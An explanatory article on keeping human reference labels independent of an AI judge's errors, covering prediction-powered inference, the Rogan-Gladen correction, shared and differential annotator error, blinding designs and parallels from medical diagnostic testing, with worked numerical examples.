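# Keeping human reference labels independent of an AI judge's errors

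## Why an AI judge is checked against human labels, and how the two come to share errors

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, that grades or labels items cheaply. Evaluators use judges to count a chatbot's correct answers, pick the better of two replies or flag harmful text when there are too many items for people to read. Judges make mistakes, so evaluators also pay people to label a small share of the same items and use those labels to correct the judge's totals. This correction cannot catch a mistake that both the people and the judge make on an item, because their labels agree.

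Take a team that wants to know how often a chatbot answers factual questions correctly. A judge marks 10,000 answers right or wrong, and human annotators mark 500 of them, which the team has picked at random. The *truth* for an answer is the value the study wants to know, here whether the answer really is correct. The *reference label* is the label the team treats as correct when it checks the judge, here the annotator's mark. The 500 answers that carry both a judge label and a reference label make up the *calibration sample*. Suppose they come out like this:

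| | Annotator: right | Annotator: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 270 | 60 | 330 |
| Judge: wrong | 30 | 140 | 170 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

On the other 9,500 answers, which no human reads, the judge marks 68% right. The judge seems lenient, since the table shows that it accepts 330 of the 500 answers while the annotators accept 300, so 68% is probably too high. The team could ignore the judge and report the annotators' 60%, but that estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points either way. Two statistical corrections let the team use both sets of labels.

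### The two usual corrections

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for machine-learning predictions in general, starts from the judge's rate on the unlabelled answers and takes off the judge's average excess over the humans:

estimated accuracy = judge's rate − average of (judge − human) on the calibration sample

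With "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0, each of the 60 answers that only the judge accepts counts as +1, each of the 30 that only the annotator accepts counts as −1, and each of the 410 agreements counts as 0. The average is 30/500, or 0.06, so the estimate is 0.68 − 0.06 = 0.62, or 62%. The method doesn't require knowing why the judge errs, and it also works for scores, medians and regression coefficients. How much it reduces the margin of error depends on how closely the judge agrees with the annotators. In this example the margin shrinks only from 4.3 points to 3.8. With a judge that disagreed with the annotators on 5% of answers, equally often in each direction, it would shrink to about 2.2. The method has spread to many kinds of AI judges. For instance, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to rankings in which a judge grades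 single documents and the evaluator wants a score for each query.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is older and works from two properties of the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly right answers that the judge marks right, and *specificity* is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks wrong. The table gives 270/300 = 0.90 for sensitivity and 140/200 = 0.70 for specificity. The judge's overall rate mixes right answers that it accepts with wrong answers that it lets through:

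judge's rate = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

Solving for the accuracy gives the correction:

estimated accuracy = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.38/0.60, or about 63%. The formula comes from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who are ill. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected figure is 2.4%. Because so few of the women have HIV, a false-positive rate of 3% accounts for more than half of the positive tests.

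Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to AI judges. They show that a judge with the error rates in the table overestimates the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it for any system above 75%. It also shrinks a true gap of 10 points between two systems to 6. The correction reverses this by dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. When that number is close to zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers almost equally often, so its acceptance rate carries hardly any information about accuracy. The corrected estimate then becomes very unstable, as Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

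Of the two corrections, prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Rogan-Gladen lets a team reuse one set of error rates on new answers, even if a different share of them is right, but it requires the strong assumption that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption to correct a judge's labels on 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers of scientific papers. Its calibration set contains no pair of two human reviewers, and the paper calls the assumption plausible but untested.

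The choice of formula matters much less when the concern is the quality of the human labels. If the calibration sample is a random draw, both formulas can be rearranged into the annotators' rate on the sample plus an adjustment for the judge, so both estimates start from the human labels. The judge's rate is 68% on the unlabelled answers and 66% on the sample. Prediction-powered inference adds those 2 points to the annotators' 60%, and Rogan-Gladen adds 2 points divided by 0.6.

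### The assumption that the human label is the truth

Both corrections therefore assume that the reference label equals the truth. The literature's usual terms, "gold" labels and "ground truth", imply the same assumption. Chen and colleagues treat the human label as the truth from the outset, and Fiedler describes calibration answers whose true label "is known from human annotation".

An annotator's preference for long replies is harmless in a study of which of two replies people prefer, because that preference is part of what the study measures. But on questions of fact, such as whether a date is right, whether a program runs, or whether a summary leaves out a side effect, an annotator can be wrong, and the same preference becomes a source of error.

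Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that, in that case, the judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. Suppose that 15 of the 270 answers which judge and annotator both accept contain a false date that neither noticed. Those 15 count as zeros in the judge-minus-human average and as successes in the estimate of sensitivity, and nothing in the table distinguishes them from the other 255.

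How far a team can repair such damage depends on whether the human and judge errors are *independent*. They are independent if, among items with the same truth, the judge is equally likely to err whether or not the human does. For example, if annotators wrongly accept one false answer in ten, they should do so equally often for false answers the judge accepts and for those it rejects. Choi and colleagues need this condition to recover the judge's real error rates from known human ones. It fails when human and judge errors cluster on the same items, which can happen in several ways.

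### Exposure, shared cues and selection

*Exposure* means that the annotator sees the judge's verdict, or another AI suggestion, before labelling. For example, suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty, and the labelling form already shows that the judge marked it "right". An annotator who would otherwise have looked up the year skims the answer and marks it right too.

Even in careful work, human labels can be influenced by the judge they are meant to check. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used an AI judge to decide whether titles suggested by AI recommenders exist in a given catalogue, and had the judge checked against human labels. The labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper lists among the threats to that check. An annotator who asks a chatbot for the answer copies the chatbot's mistakes, and these may well be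 the judge's mistakes too. *JABER* (2026), a method for controlling the quality of labels from people and AI models together, starts from the observation that judges with the same model family or training data tend to err alike.

A *shared cue* is a feature of an item that misleads both the human annotator and the AI judge, even when neither sees the other's label. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about a drug in four fluent paragraphs but give a wrong dose in the third. The judge would rate the answer highly because it is long and confident, and so would a tired annotator working alone.

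*JABER* lists response length and the order of replies among the features that sway AI judges, and both can also sway a person reading in haste. Some overlap in errors is also likely because developers train language models partly on human ratings, so a judge may have learned its preferences from the same sort of people who later check it. An error that only a specialist would notice is likely to get past both a general-purpose judge and a lay annotator, so both will tend to make mistakes on the hard items even if no surface feature has misled them.

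*Selection* happens after labeling, when humans recheck only the labels that the judge disagreed with. The team sends the 90 disputed answers in the table to a senior annotator, but not the 410 on which the judge and the original annotator agree. She therefore corrects human mistakes only where the judge didn't make the same mistake.

Rechecking only the answers on which the annotators and the judge disagree can make their errors dependent when they were mostly independent before. If the annotators had mislabelled 40 of the 500 answers, and the judge had made the same error on 10 of those, a perfect recheck of the disagreements would correct the other 30. The labels would be more accurate, but the judge would share all 10 remaining errors. An early round of Ravikumar's labelling had a related fault. The annotator chose among catalogue entries retrieved by the matching program under test,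 so the labels could never reveal an entry that the program had missed. Ravikumar discarded those labels.

Each route calls for a different study design. To limit exposure, a team can use *blinding*, which withholds the judge's verdict from annotators until their label is fixed, and it can keep AI tools out of their work. Neither step removes a shared cue, because the cue is in the answer that the annotator has to read. To address shared cues, the team needs labels that do not depend on the same sort of reading. It can take *outcome labels* from a later event or a mechanical check, such as running the program. It can plant errors in the material, so that it knows where they are. Or it can recruit from a *rater pool* (a population of annotators) unlike the people whose ratings shaped the judge, in the hope that different things fool them. Selection is a fault of *adjudication*, the further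 judgement that settles or replaces an earlier label. To correct it, the team can adjudicate some cases where the judge and the annotator agree, along with the disputes, without telling the adjudicator which label came from the judge. A study that has closed one route may still be exposed to another. For example, annotators who work blind can still share every cue with the judge.

### The same problem in medicine

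Doctors faced the same problems decades earlier, when they had to judge a new diagnostic test against a reference that was itself fallible. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, an early work to use sensitivity and specificity as measures, compared four ways of X-raying the chest for signs of tuberculosis. To score the methods, he had to know which patients showed such signs, but he could learn that only from the methods themselves, which he called "a vicious circle". The usual solution was to name one method the standard. Yerushalmy objected that this assumes the standard is always correct and delays recognition of any better method. The second objection is also fairly strong for AI judges, because a judge more accurate than its annotators loses points each time it avoids one of their mistakes.

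His own remedy was to have five specialists read the films independently and pool their readings, because he reasoned that several readers would seldom make the same mistake. This reasoning holds only if the readers' errors are independent. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) review methods for working without an error-free reference and formally state the requirement that one observer's errors be unrelated to another's, given the patient's true state. Real tests often violate this requirement. Two tests that both look for a parasite will both tend to miss a light infection, much as a judge and an annotator both miss a subtle error.

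Medical researchers also have names for the other two routes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes exposure as diagnostic review bias, in which someone who knows that the new test was positive searches the reference scan harder for disease. Selection is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, advises manufacturers against it. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that two tests can agree and both be wrong, so a study that re-examines only the disagreements doesn't check its main assumption, that the tests are right when they agree.

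The FDA also reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, which is the best available method of establishing the condition and must not take the new test's result into account. It recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" for comparisons with anything less. By that rule, the 0.90 in the table is a sensitivity only if the annotators' labels are the best available evidence of correctness and were made without using the judge's verdicts. If the annotators worked in a hurry and could see the judge's verdicts, 0.90 is a rate of agreement.

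## What independent errors achieve and what they do not

Human labels that contain mistakes can still be useful for checking a judge, depending on the kind of mistakes. Human errors can be independent of the judge's errors. They can also average to zero, which happens when false approvals are as common as false rejections. The total number of approvals is then right even if many individual labels are wrong. Human error is *differential* when its average differs between the systems or groups that a study compares. An annotator whose errors are independent of the judge's can still get the total wrong, and one who gets the total right can still favour one system.

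In this example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct. The annotators have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, so they reject 60 of the correct answers and accept 40 of the 400 wrong ones. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, so it rejects 90 correct answers and accepts 100 wrong ones. The annotators therefore accept 580 answers and the judge accepts 610. The team running the study can see the labels, but it doesn't know which 600 answers are correct.

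### The judge's apparent error rates

If the errors are independent, the annotators make the same mistake on a tenth of the answers that the judge mislabels, or 9 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. A shared cue, such as a confident tone, could raise this overlap to 27 correct answers and 30 wrong ones without the judge or the annotators making more mistakes overall.

| Of 1,000 answers | Independent errors | Shared errors |
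|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 469 | 507 |
| Only the judge accepts | 141 | 103 |
| Only the annotator accepts | 111 | 73 |
| Both reject | 279 | 317 |
| Judge's apparent sensitivity | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Judge's apparent specificity | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When the annotators' errors are independent of the judge's, the judge looks worse than it is. The annotators approved 580 answers, 40 of which are wrong. The judge correctly rejects 30 of those 40, but each rejection lowers its measured sensitivity. When the errors are shared, the judge accepts 30 of the 40, and these wrong acceptances raise its measured sensitivity.

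Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derived a formula that separates these two effects. It uses the *covariance* of the errors, which is the share of answers on which both err minus the share one would expect if the errors were independent. Among the correct answers that is 27/600 − 9/600 = 0.03, and among the wrong ones 30/400 − 10/400 = 0.05. Let A be the share of answers that the annotators accept (0.58), let Y be the judge's true sensitivity + specificity − 1 (0.60), and let C be the two covariances averaged over all answers (0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.038). Then

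apparent sensitivity = sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × (1 − human specificity) × Y / A + C / A

apparent specificity = specificity − accuracy × (1 − human sensitivity) × Y / (1 − A) + C / (1 − A)

The middle term is the effect of an imperfect reference. It is never positive for a judge that does better than chance, so under independence an annotator's errors can only lower the judge's measured score or leave it unchanged. The last term is the effect of dependence and has the same sign as C. In the example, the sums are 0.8500 − 0.0414 + 0.0655 = 0.8741 for sensitivity and 0.7500 − 0.0857 + 0.0905 = 0.7548 for specificity.

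The second sum comes out almost exactly at the judge's true specificity of 0.75 because its two terms cancel, even though the annotators mislabelled 100 of the 1,000 answers and the judge shared 57 of those mistakes. The apparent sensitivity would have been exactly right if C were 0.024, and the apparent specificity if C were 0.036. When the annotators' errors average to zero, these two values coincide, so a single value of C can make both rates exactly right. Believable error rates are therefore no evidence that the reference is sound or that its errors are independent of the judge's.

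The number of errors that the judge and annotators could share limits how far the apparent rates can move. If they never erred on the same answer, the judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.62. If the judge repeated every human mistake, these would appear to be 0.95 and 0.86. A team that knows nothing about the dependence between the errors can only work with bounds like these. The case of no overlap is plausible because covariance can be negative. Subtil and colleagues describe two tests that each detect a different subgroup of patients. A judge that catches faulty code but misses sarcasm would show the same pattern if the annotator had the opposite strengths.

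### The typhoid example

Typhoid testing provides a worked example with much stronger dependence. Doctors usually check new typhoid tests against blood culture, which almost never gives a false positive but detects only about half of typhoid cases. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) calculated how accurate a new test would appear when compared with blood culture if 20% of the people tested had typhoid and the new test's true sensitivity was 80% and its true specificity 90%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82.2%. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with typhoid, its apparent sensitivity rises to 96% and its apparent specificity to 84%.

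Among 1,000 people, 200 have typhoid. Blood culture finds 100 of them, and a new test finds 160. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 80 of the 100 patients the culture found, so its apparent sensitivity of 80% is correct. If the errors are correlated, the new test might find 96 of those 100, presumably the patients with the most bacteria in their blood, but only 64 of the 100 the culture missed. Its apparent sensitivity is then 96%, and the 36 patients both tests miss are counted as healthy people with correct negative results.

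The correlation of 0.4 is assumed. Storey and colleagues write that the real correlation is largely unknown, and 0.4 is high for tests with these error rates, whose correlation cannot exceed 0.5. They also tried a hypothetical reference test with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. With this reference, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 51% if the errors are independent, 66.8% if their correlation is 0.4, and 78.6%, close to the true 80%, if it is 0.7. Correlated errors can therefore make the estimate more or less accurate, depending on how the reference errs.

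Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, reaches the same conclusion for classifiers in general. Independent reference errors usually make a classifier look worse, while correlated errors can raise or lower its score, and inflate it when the correlation is strong. In his simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high against a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases and shared those errors with it. If half the cases are positive and the classifier repeats all of the reference's errors, the two agree on 80% of cases.

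Foody also shows that sensitivity and specificity depend on how common positive cases are when they are measured against a fallible reference. Evaluators value these measures partly because they don't vary in this way when measured against the truth. He takes a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and a reference that errs independently on 10% of cases. When only one case in ten is positive, the formula gives an apparent specificity of 0.79 but an apparent sensitivity of 0.50, because half of the reference's positives are false. A team that checks a judge for harmful text, where most items are harmless, should expect this effect even with careful annotators.

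The same problem affects comparisons between judges. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, point out that an imperfect reference can bias the comparison of two tests as well as the estimated accuracy of each. The two columns of the table could describe two judges with identical true error rates, one of which shares the annotators' weaknesses. A team choosing between them by agreement with humans would pick that judge, at 82.4% against 74.8%, even though it is worse at exposing human mistakes.

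### Why the corrected accuracy is 58% in both cases

A team often measures a judge's error rates mainly to estimate how often the chatbot is right. Dependence between the judge's and annotators' errors affects this estimate less than one might expect. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average excess over the annotators, which is 0.141 − 0.111 = 0.03 with independent errors and 0.103 − 0.073 = 0.03 with shared errors. In both cases the estimate settles at 0.61 − 0.03 = 0.58. Rogan-Gladen also gives 0.58 in both cases if the team takes the judge's error rates from a random sample of the same answers.

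The true value is 0.60, but the corrected estimate is centered on 0.58. The 2-point gap comes from the annotators, who reject 60 correct answers and accept only 40 wrong ones. The correction carries this gap into the estimate whether or not the judge makes the same mistakes. More labels only reduce the estimate's spread around 0.58.

For estimating a single system's accuracy, what matters is that human errors average to zero. If the annotators had rejected 40 correct answers instead of 60, the corrected estimate would have been right, even if the judge had made all the same mistakes. But whether the errors average to zero depends on the answers as well as the annotators. Choi and colleagues write the human bias as false approvals minus false rejections, each as a share of all answers. Annotators who approve 10% of incorrect answers and reject 10% of correct ones get the total exactly right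 when half the answers are correct, but their total is 2 points too low when 60% are correct and 6 points too low when 80% are. A team that finds its annotators' errors average to zero on one system therefore cannot assume the same for later systems.

Shared errors make the estimate look more precise, although it is just as wrong as it is with independent errors. The margin of error shrinks because the judge and annotator disagree less often, on 17.6% of answers instead of 25.2%. With 500 human labels, the variance formula that Chen and colleagues give for prediction-powered inference puts the calibration sample's part of the margin at 4.4 percentage points with independent errors and 3.7 with shared ones, about 16% less.

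Shared errors can make the judge seem worth using when it otherwise would not. The 500 human labels alone give a margin of 4.3 points. Adding the judge's labels on 9,500 further answers changes the total margin to 4.5 points if the errors are independent and 3.8 if they are shared, although the judge's true error rates are the same in both cases. PPI++, a refined version of the method, adjusts the weight given to the judge's labels and reduces these margins to about 3.8 and 3.4 points.

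Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, in small samples, PPI++ beats the human labels alone only if the judge's labels correlate strongly enough with them. The threshold depends on the number of human labels, n. For normally distributed scores it is 1/√(n − 2), so a team with 27 labels needs a correlation of at least 0.2. Errors that the judge shares with the human labels raise this correlation, just as shared correct verdicts do, so a team that picks the judge with the narrowest interval is partly selecting for shared errors.

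### Differential error

Most evaluations compare systems, and a human bias that is the same for every system doesn't harm the comparison. If annotators undercounted every system by 2 points, the gap between any two would still be correct, but a bias that varied by system would distort it.

Suppose that a second chatbot is also right on 60% of questions but writes more persuasively. The annotators still accept 90% of its correct answers, but they also accept 25% of its wrong ones, compared with 10% for the first chatbot. They now accept 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 64% of its answers, against 58% for the first chatbot. Prediction-powered inference converges to these acceptance rates, so it reports a gap of 6 points between two equally accurate systems.

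The false gap can arise without any fault in the judge. Suppose the persuasive style has no effect on the judge, so it accepts 61% of the answers from both chatbots. Its uncorrected scores then correctly show no gap. The correction creates the false gap by subtracting 3 points from the first chatbot's score and adding 3 to the second's. This can happen even when human and judge errors are fully independent within each system, because independence guards against shared mistakes, and only the annotators are making this one.

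The error is harder to notice if the style misleads the judge as well. If the judge's false approval rate rises from 25% to 40% for the second chatbot, the judge accepts 67% of that chatbot's answers, and its uncorrected scores show the same 6-point gap as the human labels. The correction is 3 points for both chatbots, as expected from a consistent judge. A test for dependence would help little, because the correlation between human and judge errors is only about 0.03 in a pool of equally many wrong answers from both chatbots, provided that the errors are independent within each chatbot. The correction works only when the style misleads the judge but not the annotators, in which case it removes the whole false gap.

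A larger calibration sample makes the problem worse. If style doesn't affect the judge, 500 human labels and 9,500 further judge labels per system give the gap a margin of error of about 6.5 points, and a careful team would report no clear difference. With 2,000 human labels per system, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, and the false gap becomes statistically significant.

Differential error also arises when annotators treat every system alike. If their sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 for every system, they accept 58% of the answers from a system that is right 60% of the time and 66% from one that is right 70% of the time. The better system gives them more correct answers to wrongly reject and fewer incorrect ones to wrongly accept, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. This error doesn't reverse a ranking, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

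Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show how large the effect can be. They simulated 50,000 items with known true labels, gave each a machine score and had two simulated coders label a random tenth. Some items were hard for both the coders and the machine. They then corrected the machine's scores with the coders' combined label, treating it as the truth. The estimated share of positive items was off on average by only 0.1 percentage points in the easier settings and 0.7 in the hardest, where the true share was about 43%. They also estimated a slope measuring how strongly the true label depended on a characteristic of the items. The slope's true value was 1, but the estimates were between 0.41 and 0.85 too low, and the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 runs.

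Although the result for the overall share was good, the estimates varied from run to run by more than their intervals allowed, and the 95% intervals contained the true share in only 43% to 82% of runs. Errors that average to zero over many simulated coders may not do so for the two coders a team hires.

Chew and Williams found a similar pattern in about 116,000 real comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks. They estimated the slope between logged-in and anonymous editors, taking a separate panel of crowdworkers as the truth. The panel's slope was −1.42, and the correction based on noisy labels missed it by 0.33. Because the panel is only a stand-in for the truth, the 0.33 measures the damage from noisy labels relative to better labels of the same kind. Adding a second coder hardly helped in either study. In the simulation, the two coders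 tended to err on the same hard items, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that both make.

### When annotators repeat the judge

In the worked example, shared errors did not change the annotators' average. Exposure to the judge's verdicts can change it, because an annotator who copies a verdict moves the human average towards the judge's.

Let a share q of the human labels simply repeat the judge, and let the annotators label the rest as they would have done unaided. Copied labels agree with the judge by construction, so each contributes zero to the average of judge minus human. Only the remaining share, 1 − q, contributes anything. If copying is equally likely on every answer, then

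correction = (1 − q) × (judge's rate − unaided human rate)

remaining bias relative to unaided humans = q × (judge's rate − unaided human rate)

Suppose a judge favours one chatbot by 9 points compared with unaided annotators. If annotators copy a third of their labels from the judge, the correction removes 6 points and leaves 3. If they copy all of them, the correction removes nothing, and the labels in the calibration sample agree perfectly with the judge.

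The rule measures the judge's bias relative to unaided humans, who also make errors. In the worked example, the judge accepts 61% of answers and unaided annotators accept 58%. If two thirds of the labels were copied from the judge, the corrected estimate would be 60%, which is the true rate. This match is luck, like the cancellation in the covariance formula, and a judge with a larger bias would pull the estimate past the true rate.

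Annotators are unlikely to copy the judge equally often on all answers. If they rely on it mostly when they are unsure, they will copy it mostly on hard answers, where they would otherwise have disagreed with it most often, and the correction will tend to remove less than 1 − q of the bias. If they copy it only on easy answers, where they would have given the same label anyway, the copying does little harm.

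A team can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether its annotators copied the judge's labels or relied on a shared cue. It has to know how they worked. If annotators whose errors are otherwise independent copy 30% of their labels from the judge, disagreement falls from 25.2% to 17.6%, the same drop as with the shared cue. But copying moves the corrected estimate to 58.9%, while the shared cue leaves it at 58%.

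### What independence makes possible

When annotators' errors are independent of the AI judge's, a team that knows how often the annotators err can separate the judge's mistakes from the annotators'. Independence does not make the human labels themselves more accurate.

The team can estimate the chatbot's accuracy even if the annotators' errors aren't independent of the judge's. If it knows that its annotators accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, it can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the 58% of answers they accept, which gives (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60. Choi and colleagues derive this correction and the resulting loss of precision. With 500 labels, the margin of error grows from 4.3 to 5.4 points. It reaches 7.6 points if the team has to estimate the annotators' error rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers verified by other means. The rates must also hold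 for the system under study, and they don't carry over from one chatbot to another that is more persuasive.

Independence becomes necessary when the team wants the judge's own error rates, for instance to use the judge on later systems without new human labels. Let a be the share of all answers that are correct and accepted by the judge, and b the share that are wrong and accepted by the judge. If the errors are independent, then

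share that both accept = 0.90 × a + 0.10 × b

share that only the judge accepts = 0.10 × a + 0.90 × b

Under independence, the left-hand sides in the table are 0.469 and 0.141, and solving the equations gives a = 0.51 and b = 0.10. Since 60% of the answers are correct and 40% are wrong, this gives the judge's true acceptance rates, which are 0.51/0.60 = 85% for correct answers and 0.10/0.40 = 25% for wrong ones.

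If the errors are in fact shared, the same calculation backfires. It credits the judge with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.87, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.87 and 0.75. The calculation assumes that the annotators' mistakes have made the judge look bad and raises its score to compensate, but shared errors have already raised it. The consequences appear when the team uses these rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula for a new system that is right 80% of the time, of whose answers the judge accepts 73%:

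| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity, uncorrected | 0.81 and 0.66 | 0.87 and 0.75 |
| The same, corrected for known human error | 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.93 and 0.87 |
| New system's accuracy from the uncorrected rates | 83% | 77% |
| New system's accuracy from the corrected rates | 80% | 75% |

Only one of the four estimates is right, and it requires known human error rates and independent errors. When the human labels and the AI judge share errors, a team that ignores human error gets closer to the truth than one that corrects for it by wrongly assuming the errors are independent.

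A team with enough independent labellers does not even need to know their error rates in advance. Two labellers who each say "right" or "wrong" produce four combinations of labels, and so three free frequencies, but there are five unknowns, which are the accuracy and each labeller's two error rates. Three labellers produce eight combinations and seven free frequencies, which matches the seven unknowns. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), by Egami and Shin, builds on the idea of using several imperfect measurements in place of any trusted label. According to *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), their method identifies the error rates of three or more machine readers if the readers' errors are independent given the true label and the item's features. Including the item's features makes the requirement milder, because errors may then cluster on long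 answers, for example, as long as the analysis takes length into account.

Even the milder requirement is hard for AI judges to meet. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The covariances in the worked example correspond to correlations of 0.28 and 0.38, so they are not extreme by comparison, although a human and an AI judge may well share fewer errors than two AI judges do. Subtil and colleagues examined cases where an analyst assumes three tests are independent but two of them share errors. In those cases, positive covariance made the tests look more accurate than they were.

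## Hiding the judge's verdict from annotators

Hiding the judge's verdict prevents annotators from copying it, and an outsider can check that a study has hidden it by looking at the labelling form. But annotators and the judge may still rely on the same cues, and annotators can still ask a chatbot in another window.

### What a team can hide

Hiding the judge's label from annotators requires hiding its numerical score and written reasons too, because both reveal the label. The reasons also direct annotators' attention to the parts of an answer that the judge relied on and away from the parts it overlooked.

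Hiding who wrote an answer helps prevent differential error, which can arise even if annotators never see the judge's verdict. Annotators who know that one chatbot is their employer's new model may judge its doubtful answers more leniently. Knowing the experimental arm, such as whether an answer came from before or after a change to a model, can also bias labels, as can knowing which group of people a writer belongs to. In the Wikipedia comments that Chew and Williams analysed, a coder who knew that an anonymous editor had written a comment might have read it as more hostile.

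*Surrogate Representation Inference*, a 2025 statistical method for correcting machine labels of texts and images, formalizes this last precaution as the assumption that, among identical texts, the human label does not depend on the writer's group. A study can guarantee this by showing coders only the text. But coders can still make more errors on one group's texts without knowing who wrote them, for example if that group writes more sarcastically and coders misread sarcasm.

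### How to keep annotators blind

In the simplest design, annotators label from scratch, on a form that contains only the item, the instructions and an empty field. The way the team prepares the items can still reveal the verdict. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes three procedures from TREC, a yearly comparison of search systems organised by the US standards institute NIST. Professional assessors and a judge built on GPT-4o both graded how relevant web passages were to a query. For some queries, the assessors worked from scratch. For others, they received the passages grouped by the judge's grade, with a note stating each group's grade. In the third procedure, they saw no grades, but the judge had already removed every passage it graded irrelevant.

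To an assessor, that last procedure looks the same as labelling from scratch. But the judge had already removed 38% of the passages, and assessors could not recover any relevant ones among them. If a team counts the discarded passages as irrelevant, the judge's measured sensitivity will be 100% regardless of its true value. Blind labels can therefore calibrate a judge only if the judge did not influence which items the annotators received. Row order can also reveal the judge's grades. If a team deletes the column of grades but leaves the rows sorted by grade, anyone who reads more than a few rows can still infer roughly how the judge graded them.

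Pooling and shuffling the items removes such clues. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested whether an Italian language model would return to the truth after they erased the internal trace of a falsehood planted in its prompt. Two people graded 25 answers from this intervention and 25 from a control that erased a random direction instead. The answers were shuffled together, and the graders saw neither which arm each came from nor the verdict of an automatic check. They found 11 corrected answers in the intervention arm and none in the control. Their labels also showed that the automatic check was unreliable, because it had counted as corrections some answers that were right all along and some that had got worse. Graders who had seen its verdicts might have accepted a few of these errors, but nobody graded the answers unblinded, so the size of that effect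 is unknown.

Some teams also want annotators to comment on the judge's verdict. They can have the software lock each annotator's label before showing her the verdict. She may then change her mind, but the first label stays on record and serves as the reference label. If the software lets a second label overwrite the first, this design offers no more protection than showing the verdict from the start.

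*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a seven-step unblinding. Its benchmark contains 615 questions from business-school cases. The judge, a small Gemini model, grades each answer against a checklist that another AI model derived from the instructor's solution. To validate the grades, three annotators with experience of marking such cases first judged whether the question and the instructor's solution were usable, then wrote their own checklist. In the third step, they saw the AI's answer for the first time and graded it against their checklist. They saw the AI-written checklist in the fourth step and the judge's score and reasons in the fifth, and rated each as acceptable, mainly acceptable or unacceptable. In the last two steps, they compared the two checklists and then the two scores.

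The judge looks much better after the reveal than before it. The annotators' scores from the third step, given before the reveal, correlate with the judge's at 0.54, and only 40% of them are within ten percentage points of the judge's. Two annotators came that close to each other 47% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. After the reveal, the annotators rated the judge's score acceptable or mainly acceptable in 96% of cases, and in 74% they preferred it to their own or thought the two equivalent. Part of this change is legitimate, because "acceptable" is a lower bar than close agreement, and an annotator may notice a point she had missed when she reads the judge's reasons. But ratings made after seeing the judge's score are exposed labels, so only the scores from the third step can serve as a reference.

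The statistics cover only ten answers, each graded by all three annotators. Even if the thirty or so pairs of scores were independent, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.75. The design also leaves one source of shared error, because the annotators and the judge both worked from the instructor's solution. If that solution overlooks a sound strategy, both are likely to mark down answers that use it.

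### What annotators do with a suggestion

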